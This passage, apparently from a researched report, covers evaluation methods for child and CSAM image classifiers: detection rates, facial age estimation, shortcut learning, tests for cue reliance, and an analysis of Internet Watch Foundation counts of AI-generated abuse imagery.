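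The figure for images alone is more relevant to image classifiers. A caption is a cue that comes with the picture, so detecting a child with its help doesn't show that a program can recognise a child from the image itself. Files on a seized device may also have no captions.

### Easier and harder test sets

A separate study by Caetano and colleagues, on children's privacy in image datasets, reported that an image-language model detected 99.0% of children. Creţu and colleagues argue that this study's test was easier. It did not count fictional depictions as children, and it measured detection only on images whose captions contained certain words, such as "children" or "family". A child mentioned in a caption is usually an important part of the picture and easy to see.

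In the Children in the Wild benchmark, a list of 211 common words for children matched the captions of only 39.5% of the images that showed a child. A test set chosen by such words would leave out most of the child images, including many with a child in the background. Creţu and colleagues asked an image-language model a similar question about the full range of images and got 87.9%. The two studies may also have used different models, so the choice of images may not explain the whole 11-point gap.

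A method can also find a smaller share of children when it is applied to new data. The team filtered both collections using the image-language model with captions and the word list. This method found 93.9% of the children in the first test set and 87.3% in the second. The team had a more accurate option for the second collection, but estimated that processing all 34 million images one after another would take 11,920 days.

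The second test set contained only 237 child images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 92%. The interval for the first is about 93% to 95%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Captions in the second collection were less carefully edited and so may have been less informative. If the filter detected 87.3% of the pictures of children, it would have left about 519,000 of them in the collection.

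### From rates to numbers of images

On the Children in the Wild dataset, the combined method with the best detection rate found about 1,573 of the 1,675 child images and missed 102. It also flagged 2,892 (35.0%) of the 8,262 images without a child, so its precision was about 35% (1,573 of 4,465 flagged images). The image-only method found 1,472 child images and produced 901 false alarms. The combined method therefore produced about 20 more false alarms for each additional child image it found.

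If all 63 disputed images showed children and the method missed every one, its detection rate would fall somewhat, to 90.5%.

Children appeared in about one in six of the test images. If only 1 in 1,000 images showed a child, precision would be far lower, as with the bicycle detector. The following figures are for 100,000 images, 100 of which show a child.

| Method | Children found | Children missed | False alarms | Precision |
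|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-language model, image only | 88 | 12 | 10,889 | 0.8% |
| Image-language model with caption, plus word list | 94 | 6 | 34,965 | 0.3% |

A reviewer would have to open about 125 images flagged by the first method, or about 373 flagged by the second, to find one that shows a child. The second method's false positive rate would have to fall from 35% to about 0.09% for half of its flagged images to show a child.

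Every picture in the test set had people in it, so the filter would raise fewer false alarms on a collection where many images had none. Creţu and colleagues' filter flagged 27.2% of the full Google collection, about 7% of which shows children, which implies a false positive rate of about 22%. If only 1 in 1,000 images showed a child, precision would still be only 0.4%, meaning that about 4 in every 1,000 flagged images would show one.

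In a CSAM pipeline, the check for sexual content would remove most of these false alarms, but not those triggered by lawful adult pornography. If the image-only rate of 10.9% carried over, 10,000 pornographic pictures of adults would produce up to 1,090 wrong CSAM flags. The rate for pornography could be higher or lower, since the benchmark used everyday web pictures.

### Estimating age from faces

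Age estimators can be quite accurate for children when the face is clearly visible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests programs that developers submit. *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, published in the trade publication Biometric Update, summarises 2026 results on about 6.2 million visa photographs. The best program's estimates were off by an average of 0.91 years for children up to 12 and 1.45 years for those aged 13 to 17. For adults aged 18 to 64, the best average error was 2.6 years.

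An average error of 1.45 years matters much more near 18 than for a young child. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a program with that average error would judge about 39% of people aged seventeen and a half to be 18 or over, along with about 14% of those who have just turned 16 and 1% of those who have just turned 14.

Real age estimates are probably too high for younger people and too low for older people. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* found this broad tendency across programs in a second analysis of NIST's data, and two of the most accurate programs clearly overestimated teenagers' ages. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern for its own model on every dataset it used, with estimates changing from too high to too low at around 30 to 40 years. The model was most accurate for children up to five,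 with an average error of 0.75 years. A child detector with this bias will miss more older teenagers than its average error suggests.

NIST mainly examines age checks for sales and online services, where the concern is accepting a minor as an adult. It calls this mistake a false positive, but for a child detector it is a missed child. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated August 2025) measured how often programs judged minors to be 25 or older. On photographs from immigration offices, the rate ranged across programs from 0.1% to 24.6% for 14-year-olds and from 1.9% to 52.2% for 17-year-olds. Each error was at least seven years, and with a threshold of 18 the programs would have taken more of these teenagers for adults.

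How often programs made this mistake also varied by sex and region of birth. They generally made it more often for girls than boys, with some exceptions. Among 17-year-old boys, it was usually least common for those born in eastern Europe. A detector built on such an estimator could therefore miss more children in some groups than others.

Lower-quality photographs made the errors more common. Biometric Update searched the 2026 results for programs that wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of underage people for both sexes, at two age limits and on every type of photograph that NIST used for this test, and found only one among 61. Updates can also make age estimates for children worse. One developer's update reduced the average error for people of 65 and over from 10.3 to 5.9 years but raised it for children from 2.9 to 11.9 years. Anyone who uses an age estimator to find children needs to retest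 it on children after each update.

All of these photographs come from official settings, where the subject usually faces a camera. Tests on them measure how well a program can estimate age once it has a usable face. The Children in the Wild results also cover finding the face, and their lower detection rates are closer to what a developer should expect from everyday pictures.

#### AI-generated faces

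An invented person has no true age, so a program's estimate can be judged only against how old the person looks, as in the English legal test for pseudo-photographs. Age estimators already seem to respond to apparent age to some extent. In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, the average error on one set of photographs labelled with both true and perceived ages was 4.75 years when measured against true ages and 4.22 years against perceived ages.

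It is less clear how well these programs work on generated images of children. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) used a face-based classifier to sort AI-generated portraits into age groups, and checked it on portraits from eight image generators. The classifier put 86% of faces in the right age group on a photographic dataset without children or adolescents, but averaged 73% once two datasets that include them were added. These figures come from photographs, so they do not establish how well it would perform on generated images of children.

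Kireev and colleagues cite a study in which age estimators trained on human faces performed poorly on 980 illustrations from children's books. The estimators may do better on realistic generated faces, which are much closer to photographs. Researchers could test this without any abuse material, since at least two public datasets consist entirely of AI-generated children's faces.

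## How to test whether a detector follows the category or its cues

Testing whether a detector follows the category or its cues requires images of the category without its usual cues, and images of the cues without the category. People mostly photograph cows in pasture, for example, so a photograph of a cow on a beach shows the category without a usual cue. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tried three photographs of cows on a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. The other two photographs showed cows on a beach. The top five labels for one included no animal, and for the other the most specific animal label was "mammal".

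### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing because it had learned to classify by position.

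At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Most test sets are random samples from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same regularities, and all three rules pass. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't help, because only pictures that break a regularity can separate the rules. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

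Networks also tend to favour features that are easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) showed, in experiments with altered backgrounds, that a network's reliance on a feature depends both on how easy it is to extract and on how well it predicts the label. A pasture is a large area of green, while the shape of a cow is harder to compute, so a network may rely on the pasture even where the cow is the better evidence. If every cow in the training set stood in pasture, the labels would not even determine whether the intended category was cows or pasture. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) deliberately created this situation with bird pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird.

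Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test on shifted data must differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined correct answer, and be difficult for most current models. The last condition helps researchers choose worthwhile benchmarks, but someone auditing a single detector can ignore it, because the result is informative even if the detector passes easily.

### Cue reliance as a number

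Let *d*₁ be the detection rate on images that show the category with the cue, and *d*₀ the rate on images that show it without the cue. Let *f*₁ and *f*₀ be the false positive rates on images outside the category, again with and without the cue. Cue reliance then has one part for detections and one for false alarms:

*D* = *d*₁ − *d*₀ and *F* = *f*₁ − *f*₀.

An invented cow detector finds 96% of cows in pasture and 61% of cows elsewhere, so *D* is 35 percentage points. If *q* is the share of cow pictures taken in pasture, the overall detection rate is

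*d* = *qd*₁ + (1 − *q*)*d*₀ = *d*₀ + *qD*.

The detector finds 94% of all the cows in a collection where 95% of them are in pasture, but the same detector finds 68% in a collection where only 20% are in pasture.

The same detector might flag 12% of cow-free pictures of pasture and 2% of other cow-free pictures. *F* is then 10 points, and false alarms are six times as common in pasture as elsewhere. A program that reacts only to pasture would have a *D* and an *F* of 100 points each.

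Low values of *D* and *F* do not establish concept fidelity. Both are zero for a program that flags every picture, and for one that flags pictures at random. They also depend on the threshold score at which the detector flags a picture. If the developer lowers this threshold until the detector finds 99% of cows in pasture and 93% elsewhere, *D* shrinks from 35 points to 6, but false alarms increase and the model still scores every picture as before. A tester should therefore report all four rates, measured at the threshold that users will apply.

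*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) provides figures for the same calculation on a real model, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text. The paper tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Treated as a waterbird detector, CLIP identified 88.3% of waterbirds shown on water and 70.1% of those shown on land, so *D* was 18.2 points. It mistook 9.5% of landbirds shown on water for waterbirds, and 0.9% of those shown on land, so *F* was 8.6 points. The false alarm rate was therefore about ten times as high on water as on land, which would matter a great deal in a collection with few waterbirds.

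### Comparing groups of photographs

A tester can measure the four rates by sorting photographs by category and cue. Researchers often summarise the results as *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies this measure to UrbanCars, a set of composite images where the task is to tell urban cars from country cars. The two cues are the background scene and a nearby object, such as a traffic light for urban cars or a cow for country cars.

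Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, trained two standard networks on UrbanCars. Average accuracy was 94.7%, but accuracy in the worst group was 47.7%, slightly below chance. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 96.8% and worst-group accuracy was 75.8%. Training that focused on the worst group raised that group's accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.0% but lowered the average to 95.0%. A developer who compared only the averages would have chosen the standard network, which failed more often when the cue was misleading.

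Another way to expose reliance on a cue is to test the classifier on equal numbers of images for each combination of cue and label. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) trained classifiers on data in which the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time, then tested them on 1,000 balanced images. A classifier that used only the cue would score 98% on the training data and 50% on the balanced set.

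Rare groups are difficult to measure precisely. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 90% for cows everywhere, and the test set has 950 cows in pasture and 50 elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for *D* extends about 8.5 points in each direction, so a measured difference of zero would not rule out moderate reliance. With 1,000 cows in each group, the margin is about 2.6 points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods of correcting cue reliance on scarce data. They had so few images from the rare groups that they could not reliably choose between models or settings. Most of the methods also needed somebody to label the groups, and an automated substitute had trouble with complex features.

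Groups of real photographs may also differ in more than the cue. CounterAnimal divides wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal into those with common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and those with unusual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. Models score lower on the unusual group, and many people took the gap as a measure of reliance on backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by replacing the backgrounds in both groups with plain grey. CLIP's gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. If backgrounds were the whole cause, it should have fallen to about zero, so the photographs with unusual backgrounds are probably harder for other reasons too.

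For a variant of CLIP that takes an outline of the animal as extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because the background stays in the picture, but *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports similar results. A smaller version of CLIP had a gap of 15.5 points on whole photographs and 13.2 points on the animals alone. A tester who calculated *D* from the whole photographs would have blamed the background for differences that mostly had other causes.

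### Comparing edited pairs

A tester can edit an image to change an object's surroundings while keeping the object the same. For example, they can cut a cow out of a photograph, paste it onto a pasture and onto a beach, and run the detector on both versions. Wang and Lu define the effect of a cue on one image as the model's score for its predicted category with the cue present, minus its score for that category with the cue removed. This measure captures changes in score that are too small to change the predicted category.

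They discard pairs in which the edit failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces. They also discard pairs in which the cue had little effect, because they want to trace that effect through the network. A tester who wants to know how much the detector relies on the cue on average has to keep the pairs with little effect, or the estimate will be too high.

Pairs also reveal reliance on the background that group averages hide. Suppose the detector finds 110 of 200 cows in both versions, 70 only in pasture, 4 only on the beach and 16 in neither. *D* is (70 − 4)/200, or 33 points. If instead it found 30 cows only in pasture and another 30 only on the beach, *D* would be zero, even though changing the background changed the answer for 60 cows. Testers should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction.

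Cutting out an object and pasting it onto a new background can itself cause a model to make errors. *Noise or Signal* (2020) controlled for this by comparing two sets of pasted images, one with backgrounds from other pictures of the same category and one with random backgrounds. The difference in accuracy measured how much the model relied on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) placed each of 33 object categories on the same set of backgrounds, so that no background favoured any category.

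Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied how much an object mismatched its background. They combined 12,321 cut-out objects with 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They measured the distance between an object and a background by how differently ten trained classifiers, on average, represent the object's category and the category the background came from. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as this distance grew, scoring 9 to 19 points lower on the most distant combinations than on the closest.

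The decline remained after the researchers controlled statistically for the object's position and size and for the particular objects and backgrounds used. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, it also remained after they controlled for visible edges. But distances based on word meanings or a taxonomy produced quite different curves. A tester needs to define an "unusual" background before running the test, because the definition can change the result.

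The same study tested objects and backgrounds separately. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original pictures. Given only the backgrounds, six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 categories. These models relied mostly on the object but also made some use of its surroundings.

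Edited pairs work best for cues that an editor can separate from the object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) controlled the evidence from the object and from the shortcut, and found that training reduced reliance on the shortcut most easily when it could be separated from the object. Colour is harder to remove than a background because it is part of the object. The paper also found that reliance on backgrounds and colours grew with the strength of the correlation in the training data, so it is better to report how much a detector relies on a cue than whether it does.

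Image-language models need such tests too. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gave models an original picture and an altered version and asked them to compare a particular feature. In several subject areas, the models still often gave the answer typical of the object instead of the one shown in the altered picture.

### What explanations add

All the tests above require someone to suspect a cue first. Explanation methods examine a model's internals and may suggest which cues to test. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes several that use concepts people can name. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) finds a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to a concept such as grass, and measures how sensitive the prediction is to that direction. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then derives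 the category from them, so a person can correct a concept and see whether the predicted category changes.

Such methods usually need a list of concepts in advance, so they can miss cues that nobody thought to include. Sparse autoencoders, which don't need a list, are additional networks that re-express a model's internal description of an image as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses them to find recurring visual concepts in a dataset without manual labels and to measure how strongly each appears in an image. A person can then look for concepts that appear with the category suspiciously often. A feature for grass would show that the model represents grass, but not whether its answers about cows depend on it. Testing that requires changing the grass, either in the picture or inside the model.

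Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the answer, have a similar weakness. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) cites research in which such maps failed basic sanity checks, and notes that models use some features people cannot notice. Wang and Lu replaced the internal data at the cue's location with data from the version without the cue, one layer at a time. Typically, by about 60% of the way through the network, this no longer undid the cue's effect, because its influence had spread to other locations. A map taken from a late layer could therefore highlight the cow while the answer still depended on the pasture.

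An explanation method also needs testing, which researchers can do by planting a cue of known strength. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with a planted shortcut at 11 levels, from absent to always present. As the classifiers relied more on the shortcut, the method should have assigned less importance to real concepts. It did so fairly consistently, with correlations of 0.85 on pictures of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. This shows that the method can track a shift away from real concepts, but not that it would identify an unknown cue.

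### Passing with a different cue

A detector that finds cows equally well in pasture and on beaches may be recognising their ear tags. A test that changes only the background cannot detect this, because the tags stay on the cows. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such a test mainly confirms that a model avoids particular known shortcuts, and leaves open whether it uses meaningful features. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case, in which rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze were smelling the paint. Their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

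Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites earlier work that named this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, and notes that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. It also cites a theoretical result that two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere. In general, therefore, testers cannot identify the shortcuts from the training data alone. They have to add knowledge of what the category is, such as that a cow without an ear tag is still a cow.

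A detector can also rely on any one of several cues. If it flags any picture with pasture or an ear tag, it will still find every tagged cow after the tester removes the pasture, and every cow in pasture after the tester removes the tag. Only removing both shows that the detector relies on these cues. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five cues, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, or 64 groups once the test includes pictures without cows. A feasible compromise is to remove each cue separately and then all of them together.

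### Failing for some other reason

A detector that recognises cows by their shape may still fail on an edited picture if the editing damaged the shape. Suppose it finds 96% of cows in the original pasture photographs, 88% after the tester pastes them onto a different pasture, and 70% after pasting them onto a beach. The total drop is 26 points, of which 8 come from pasting and 18 from the change of scene. Even the 18 may overstate the effect of the scene, because a cow cut from a sunny field may match the light of another field better than that of a beach. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate such visual compatibility from the mismatch in meaning between object and scene.

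Unedited photographs from a new setting have the opposite weakness, since many things change at once. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Its error rate was 19.06% at the locations it was trained on and 41.04% at new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animals, the rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. This halved the gap, from about 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations.

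Cropping removed most of the background, but it also made the animals larger in the classifier's input, so removing the background doesn't fully explain the improvement. The remaining gap may come from lighting, camera angle or the background still visible inside the crop. The mix of species was similar across locations, so it probably explains little of the gap. A poor result in a new setting therefore shows that the detector doesn't transfer well, but not which cue, if any, is responsible. This is also true when the new images are AI-generated.

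Some models register the object but still give the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues examined a network that divides a picture into small patches, and found that many patches favoured the correct category in some of the pictures it got wrong. A rule that used this information to reconsider the network's top two categories corrected 4,277 errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. It raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points, measured on the same images that the researchers had used to choose the rule. Such errors are still failures to follow the category, but a developer might try improving how the network combines its evidence before collecting more training images.

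### When context belongs to the category

The tests so far work only if removing a cue leaves the correct answer unchanged, which isn't true for some categories. For example, a highways agency might want a detector for cattle loose on a road. If a tester replaces the road with a field, the picture no longer belongs to the category, and a good detector should stop flagging it. A tester who kept the old label would count this correct response as a failure and might select a detector that ignores roads. Context also sometimes counts when judging an image under the law on abuse imagery, for instance when the image belongs to a series.

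People who know the category should relabel every edited picture without seeing the detector's answer. The detector's answer should change when the label changes and otherwise stay the same. If the labellers disagree about a picture, the tester can report it separately. Wang and Lu likewise train their correction method only on pairs where removing the cue leaves the label unchanged.

Context can also be legitimate evidence when it is not part of the definition. A blurred brown shape in a pasture is more likely to be a cow than the same shape at sea. On CounterAnimal, *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* reports that CLIP, given the whole picture, recognised 83.5% of animals on common backgrounds and 68.0% on rare ones. Combining that prediction with one for the animal alone raised the figures to 85.7% and 68.6%, which was better than using the animal alone. When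 Wang and Lu removed the cue from the input on Waterbirds, accuracy rose by about 10 points in the worst group but fell from 98.1% to 93.0% on pictures where the cue agreed with the label. Some reliance on context can therefore improve average accuracy, but how much is acceptable depends on how serious it would be to miss a cow away from pasture.

### Results that would support a claim of fidelity

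Besides showing that a detector ignores a cue, a tester has to show that it responds to the category. To check this, the tester can remove the cow and leave the pasture, fence and other cues in place, or replace the cow with a horse. An edit that keeps both the cow and the cues, such as pasting the cow onto another pasture, tests whether the editing itself changes the detector's output. The following table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern of results, assuming that the detector flags the original pictures and the edits leave the correct label clear.

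| Cue removed, cow kept | Cow removed, cues kept | Control edit | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still flags | Stops flagging | Still flags | Follows the category, as far as the tested cues are concerned |
| Still flags | Still flags | Still flags | Relies on another cue that remains in the picture |
| Stops flagging | Still flags | Still flags | Relies on the removed cue |
| Stops flagging | Stops flagging | Still flags | Needs both the cow and the cue |
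| Stops flagging | Either | Stops flagging | Editing damage, so no conclusion |

Only the pattern in the top row supports the conclusion that the detector follows the category, and it should hold whether the tester removes the known cues one at a time or all together. The detection rate must also be high and the false positive rate low in every group, and the rarest group must have enough images to rule out a difference that would matter in use.

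A result from edited pictures is more convincing if the test gives a similar result on unedited photographs that lack the usual cues. Editing may leave artefacts, and unedited photographs may simply be harder to classify, so the two tests are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. An explanation method that has been shown to detect deliberately planted cues can then help testers look for cues that nobody has listed.

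A claim about a test's result should name the cues, the kinds of picture and the threshold tested. For a cow detector, another tester could check the claim that "at the threshold used in practice, the detection rate on farm photographs falls by at most 3 percentage points without pasture, fences and ear tags". No finite set of tests could show that the detector "has learned what a cow is", because that would require ruling out every other cue.

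## What the Internet Watch Foundation reports about AI-generated material

Developers have mostly built and tested CSAM classifiers on photographs, so AI-generated CSAM is a distribution shift for them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has monitored this material since early 2023, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), and regularly publishes counts of what its staff find. The counts are of little use for judging how well classifiers work, but IWF analysts have also described losing a visual cue that once helped them recognise AI-generated images.

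### How the IWF finds and assesses images

The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* describes the charity's hotline as Europe's largest centre for assessing CSAM and having it removed. In 2025, staff assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained CSAM or led to it.

Many of these reports come from the IWF's own staff. In 2024, proactive searching accounted for 63% of the hotline's work, according to the IWF's *Hotline assessment overview*. The rest came from outside sources, including the public, the police, member companies, other hotlines and children who reported images of themselves.

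A person assesses every report. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* lists 17 analysts, who search for material and handle reports, and 14 assessors, who grade images and videos. Another team of five, under a different director, checks the grading for accuracy and consistency. For a single image, the assessor records one severity grade and the apparent age and sex of each child. Videos and collages get a severity grade but no details of individual children. The IWF's software then creates a hash of the file, and the accompanying record shows whether it is AI-generated.

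IWF assessors are cautious when they cannot be sure of someone's age. In 2025, they reviewed more than 600,000 images and videos from CAID, the British police database, and judged a significant proportion non-criminal. In many cases, the content did not meet the legal threshold or they could not be completely confident that the person was a child. In October 2025, the IWF introduced an "exploitative" category that includes such borderline images. Assessors placed more than 72,000 images in it in just over two months, including some that had previously counted as lawful.

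### How analysts decide that an image is AI-generated

Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) reports that the IWF's grounds for labelling an image as AI-generated include obvious mistakes in the picture and what the victim says about it. Analysts probably use context too. The IWF describes finding both new synthetic images of well-known victims and services that sell generated content. In either case, an analyst could work out where an image came from without seeing a flaw in it.

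Analysts used to mention an overly polished look when asked how they recognised AI-generated images. In the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, an analyst writes that this "no longer applied" in 2025 because styles had become more varied. Many generated images still look glossy and airbrushed, but others have the poor lighting and grain of ordinary photographs.

A polished look suggests that an image was made by AI but has no bearing on whether it shows abuse. The loss of that polish therefore matters most for analysts and for provenance detectors, which are systems that detect whether an image was made by AI, whatever it depicts. It could help or hurt a CSAM classifier. A classifier trained on photographs might handle an ordinary-looking generated image better than a glossy one, because the ordinary-looking image is closer to its training data. But a classifier that relies on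 surroundings could still fail on a realistic image with unusual surroundings.

The analyst's account is based on long experience, not on a test with images of known origin, so it doesn't show how often analysts now mistake a generated image for a photograph, or the reverse. Software may also detect statistical traces that people cannot see, so it may still be able to tell the two apart when analysts can't.

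Analysts can usually act without knowing whether an image is AI-generated. A realistic generated image is as illegal in the UK as a photograph, so the IWF adds it to the same hash list and seeks its removal. Mislabelling an image therefore has little effect on whether it is removed, but it does change the statistics. Analysts count an image as AI-generated only if they have some reason to label it that way, so the most convincing images are probably the most likely to be missing from the count.

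### What the counts show

The IWF counts AI-generated material in several units. One report may lead to a single image or to a page with hundreds, so the two counts can change at very different rates. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports that contained realistic AI-generated CSAM, while the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026) gives the 2025 total for images and videos.

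| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | – |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | – |
| Still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |

The 2024 figure for still images is the combined total minus the 13 videos. The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), published in January, gave an early count of 3,440 videos for 2025. Analysts also assessed 81 AI-generated images in 2025 as "prohibited", the legal class for images that don't look like photographs. The count of 4,586 realistic images excludes these.

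Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports rose by 154% and the combined total of images and videos by 14%. Videos increased more than 260-fold, while still images fell by about 35%. Because videos account for all the growth in the combined total, that total is misleading about whether image classifiers are being given more synthetic material.

The number of still images then rose sharply. In October 2026, the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the figure as 6,310, excluding videos. That is 38% more than the annual report's 4,586 for 2025, so the headline's 40% probably comes from a slightly lower count for that year. The monthly average was about 1,050 images, compared with 380 in 2025 and 590 in 2024, but the half-year total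 was still about 10% below the total for all of 2024. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) was still citing 6,310 in November, so there seems to be no later count.

The size of the reported increase also depends on which periods are compared. In July 2025, the IWF (2025) reported AI-generated CSAM on 210 webpages in the first half of that year, up 400% from 42 in the first half of 2024. But the total for 2024 was 245, which implies 203 in the second half. If the IWF counted all these pages the same way, the number barely changed between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Videos were still increasing in 2025, from 1,286 in the first half to 2,157 in the second.

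Other published figures measure different things. Report Remove, a service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026 and 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) points out that the children believed these images were faked, but AI was not necessarily involved. IBTimes UK also cites Childlight, a research institute in Edinburgh, which counted more than 400,000 reports involving AI-generated abuse material in 2025. That is over 800 times the IWF's 491 reports, too large a gap to treat the two figures as measures of the same thing.

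### A small share of confirmed images

The IWF confirmed 449,298 images as CSAM in 2025, of which 4,586 (about 1%) were AI-generated. The IWF (2026) also confirmed 63,682 criminal videos that year. If that total includes the 3,443 AI-generated videos, they made up about 5% of it.

If a test set has the same mix as the IWF's confirmed images, the overall detection rate will barely reflect performance on AI-generated images. A detector that found 90% of the photographs and none of the AI-generated images would still find 89% of the whole set. A tester has to report the two groups separately, but a random sample of 1,000 confirmed images would contain only about ten AI-generated ones.

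Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images in 2025, compared with 77% of the other confirmed images. The most common age group in the AI-generated images was 7 to 10, at 44%, whereas in the others it was 11 to 13. These are percentages of images and cannot be read as percentages of children, because creators sometimes produce large sets that show the same child.

The AI-generated images also differed from the others in severity. Of the AI-generated images, 64% were in the lowest of the three categories and 23% in the highest, compared with 50% and 15% of the others. The remaining 13% and 35% were in the middle category. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* instead gives 33% and 23% for the highest category. Both sets of figures show a larger share of AI-generated images in the highest category, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

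Such differences can distort a comparison between generated images and photographs. Suppose a bicycle detector finds 95% of large bicycles and 75% of small ones, in photographs and AI-generated pictures alike. If half of the photographs show large bicycles, it finds 85% of the bicycles in them. If 80% of the generated pictures show large bicycles, it finds 91% of the bicycles in those. The detector appears to do better on generated pictures, although their origin does not affect its accuracy. To avoid this mistake with CSAM, a tester would have to compare images with similar apparent ages and severity.

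Part of the difference in age may come from how the IWF confirms ages. For older teenagers, staff often ask the police, another hotline or a child-reporting service to verify a person's age, which is impossible if the person is invented. English law requires only that the predominant impression is of a child, but cautious assessors may still leave out generated images of people who look about 17. Another explanation, suggested by the IWF, is that some image generators may produce younger children more easily.

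### Why the counts can rise or fall

The IWF warns that its findings "should not be interpreted as a measure of global prevalence". Analysts find much of the material through their own searches, so one large collection can add thousands of images to a year's total. If all the AI-generated images and videos came from the reports in the table, each report led to an average of about 37 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. In that case, analysts found AI-generated material in more places in 2025, but less of it in each.

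Totals for all kinds of CSAM show similar swings. The IWF confirmed 734,048 images and videos in 2024, and its separate image and video totals for 2025 add up to about 513,000. That is an apparent fall of 30%, although the number of confirmed reports rose by 7% in 2025. The amount of police material that staff assess may explain some of the difference, and the IWF may also have changed how it counts.

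The counts measure files, so a large total may include many versions of the same picture. Staff do not assess exact copies again, but a copy with a single changed pixel gets a new hash and can count as another image.

The loss of the polished look also means that analysts may recognise a smaller share of the AI-generated images they see, a problem that more searching cannot solve. Leaving aside photographs that analysts wrongly label as generated, the recorded number is the number of generated images they see multiplied by the share they recognise. Suppose a picture archive receives 1,000 generated pictures of bicycles one year and its staff recognise 80% of them, then it receives 2,000 the next year and they recognise 40%. The archive would record 800 in both years, even though the actual number had doubled.

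The IWF publishes the equivalent of *Nr* but no estimate of *r*. The 35% fall in still images could mean that creators had moved to video, that analysts were searching elsewhere or that they recognised fewer of the generated images they saw. The rise in 2026 does not show that recognition has improved, since *N* may have grown faster than *r* fell. Debi Fry, Childlight's global director of data, similarly warns that better detection and reporting may explain part of the growth in her institute's much larger count.

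### No measure of missed images

These counts don't measure how often automated classifiers miss AI-generated CSAM. Measuring that requires a set of images already known to be AI-generated CSAM and the classifier's result for each. The IWF's published datasets cover reports, webpages, images, videos, children and hashes, but none records how a platform's classifier labelled an image before an analyst found it.

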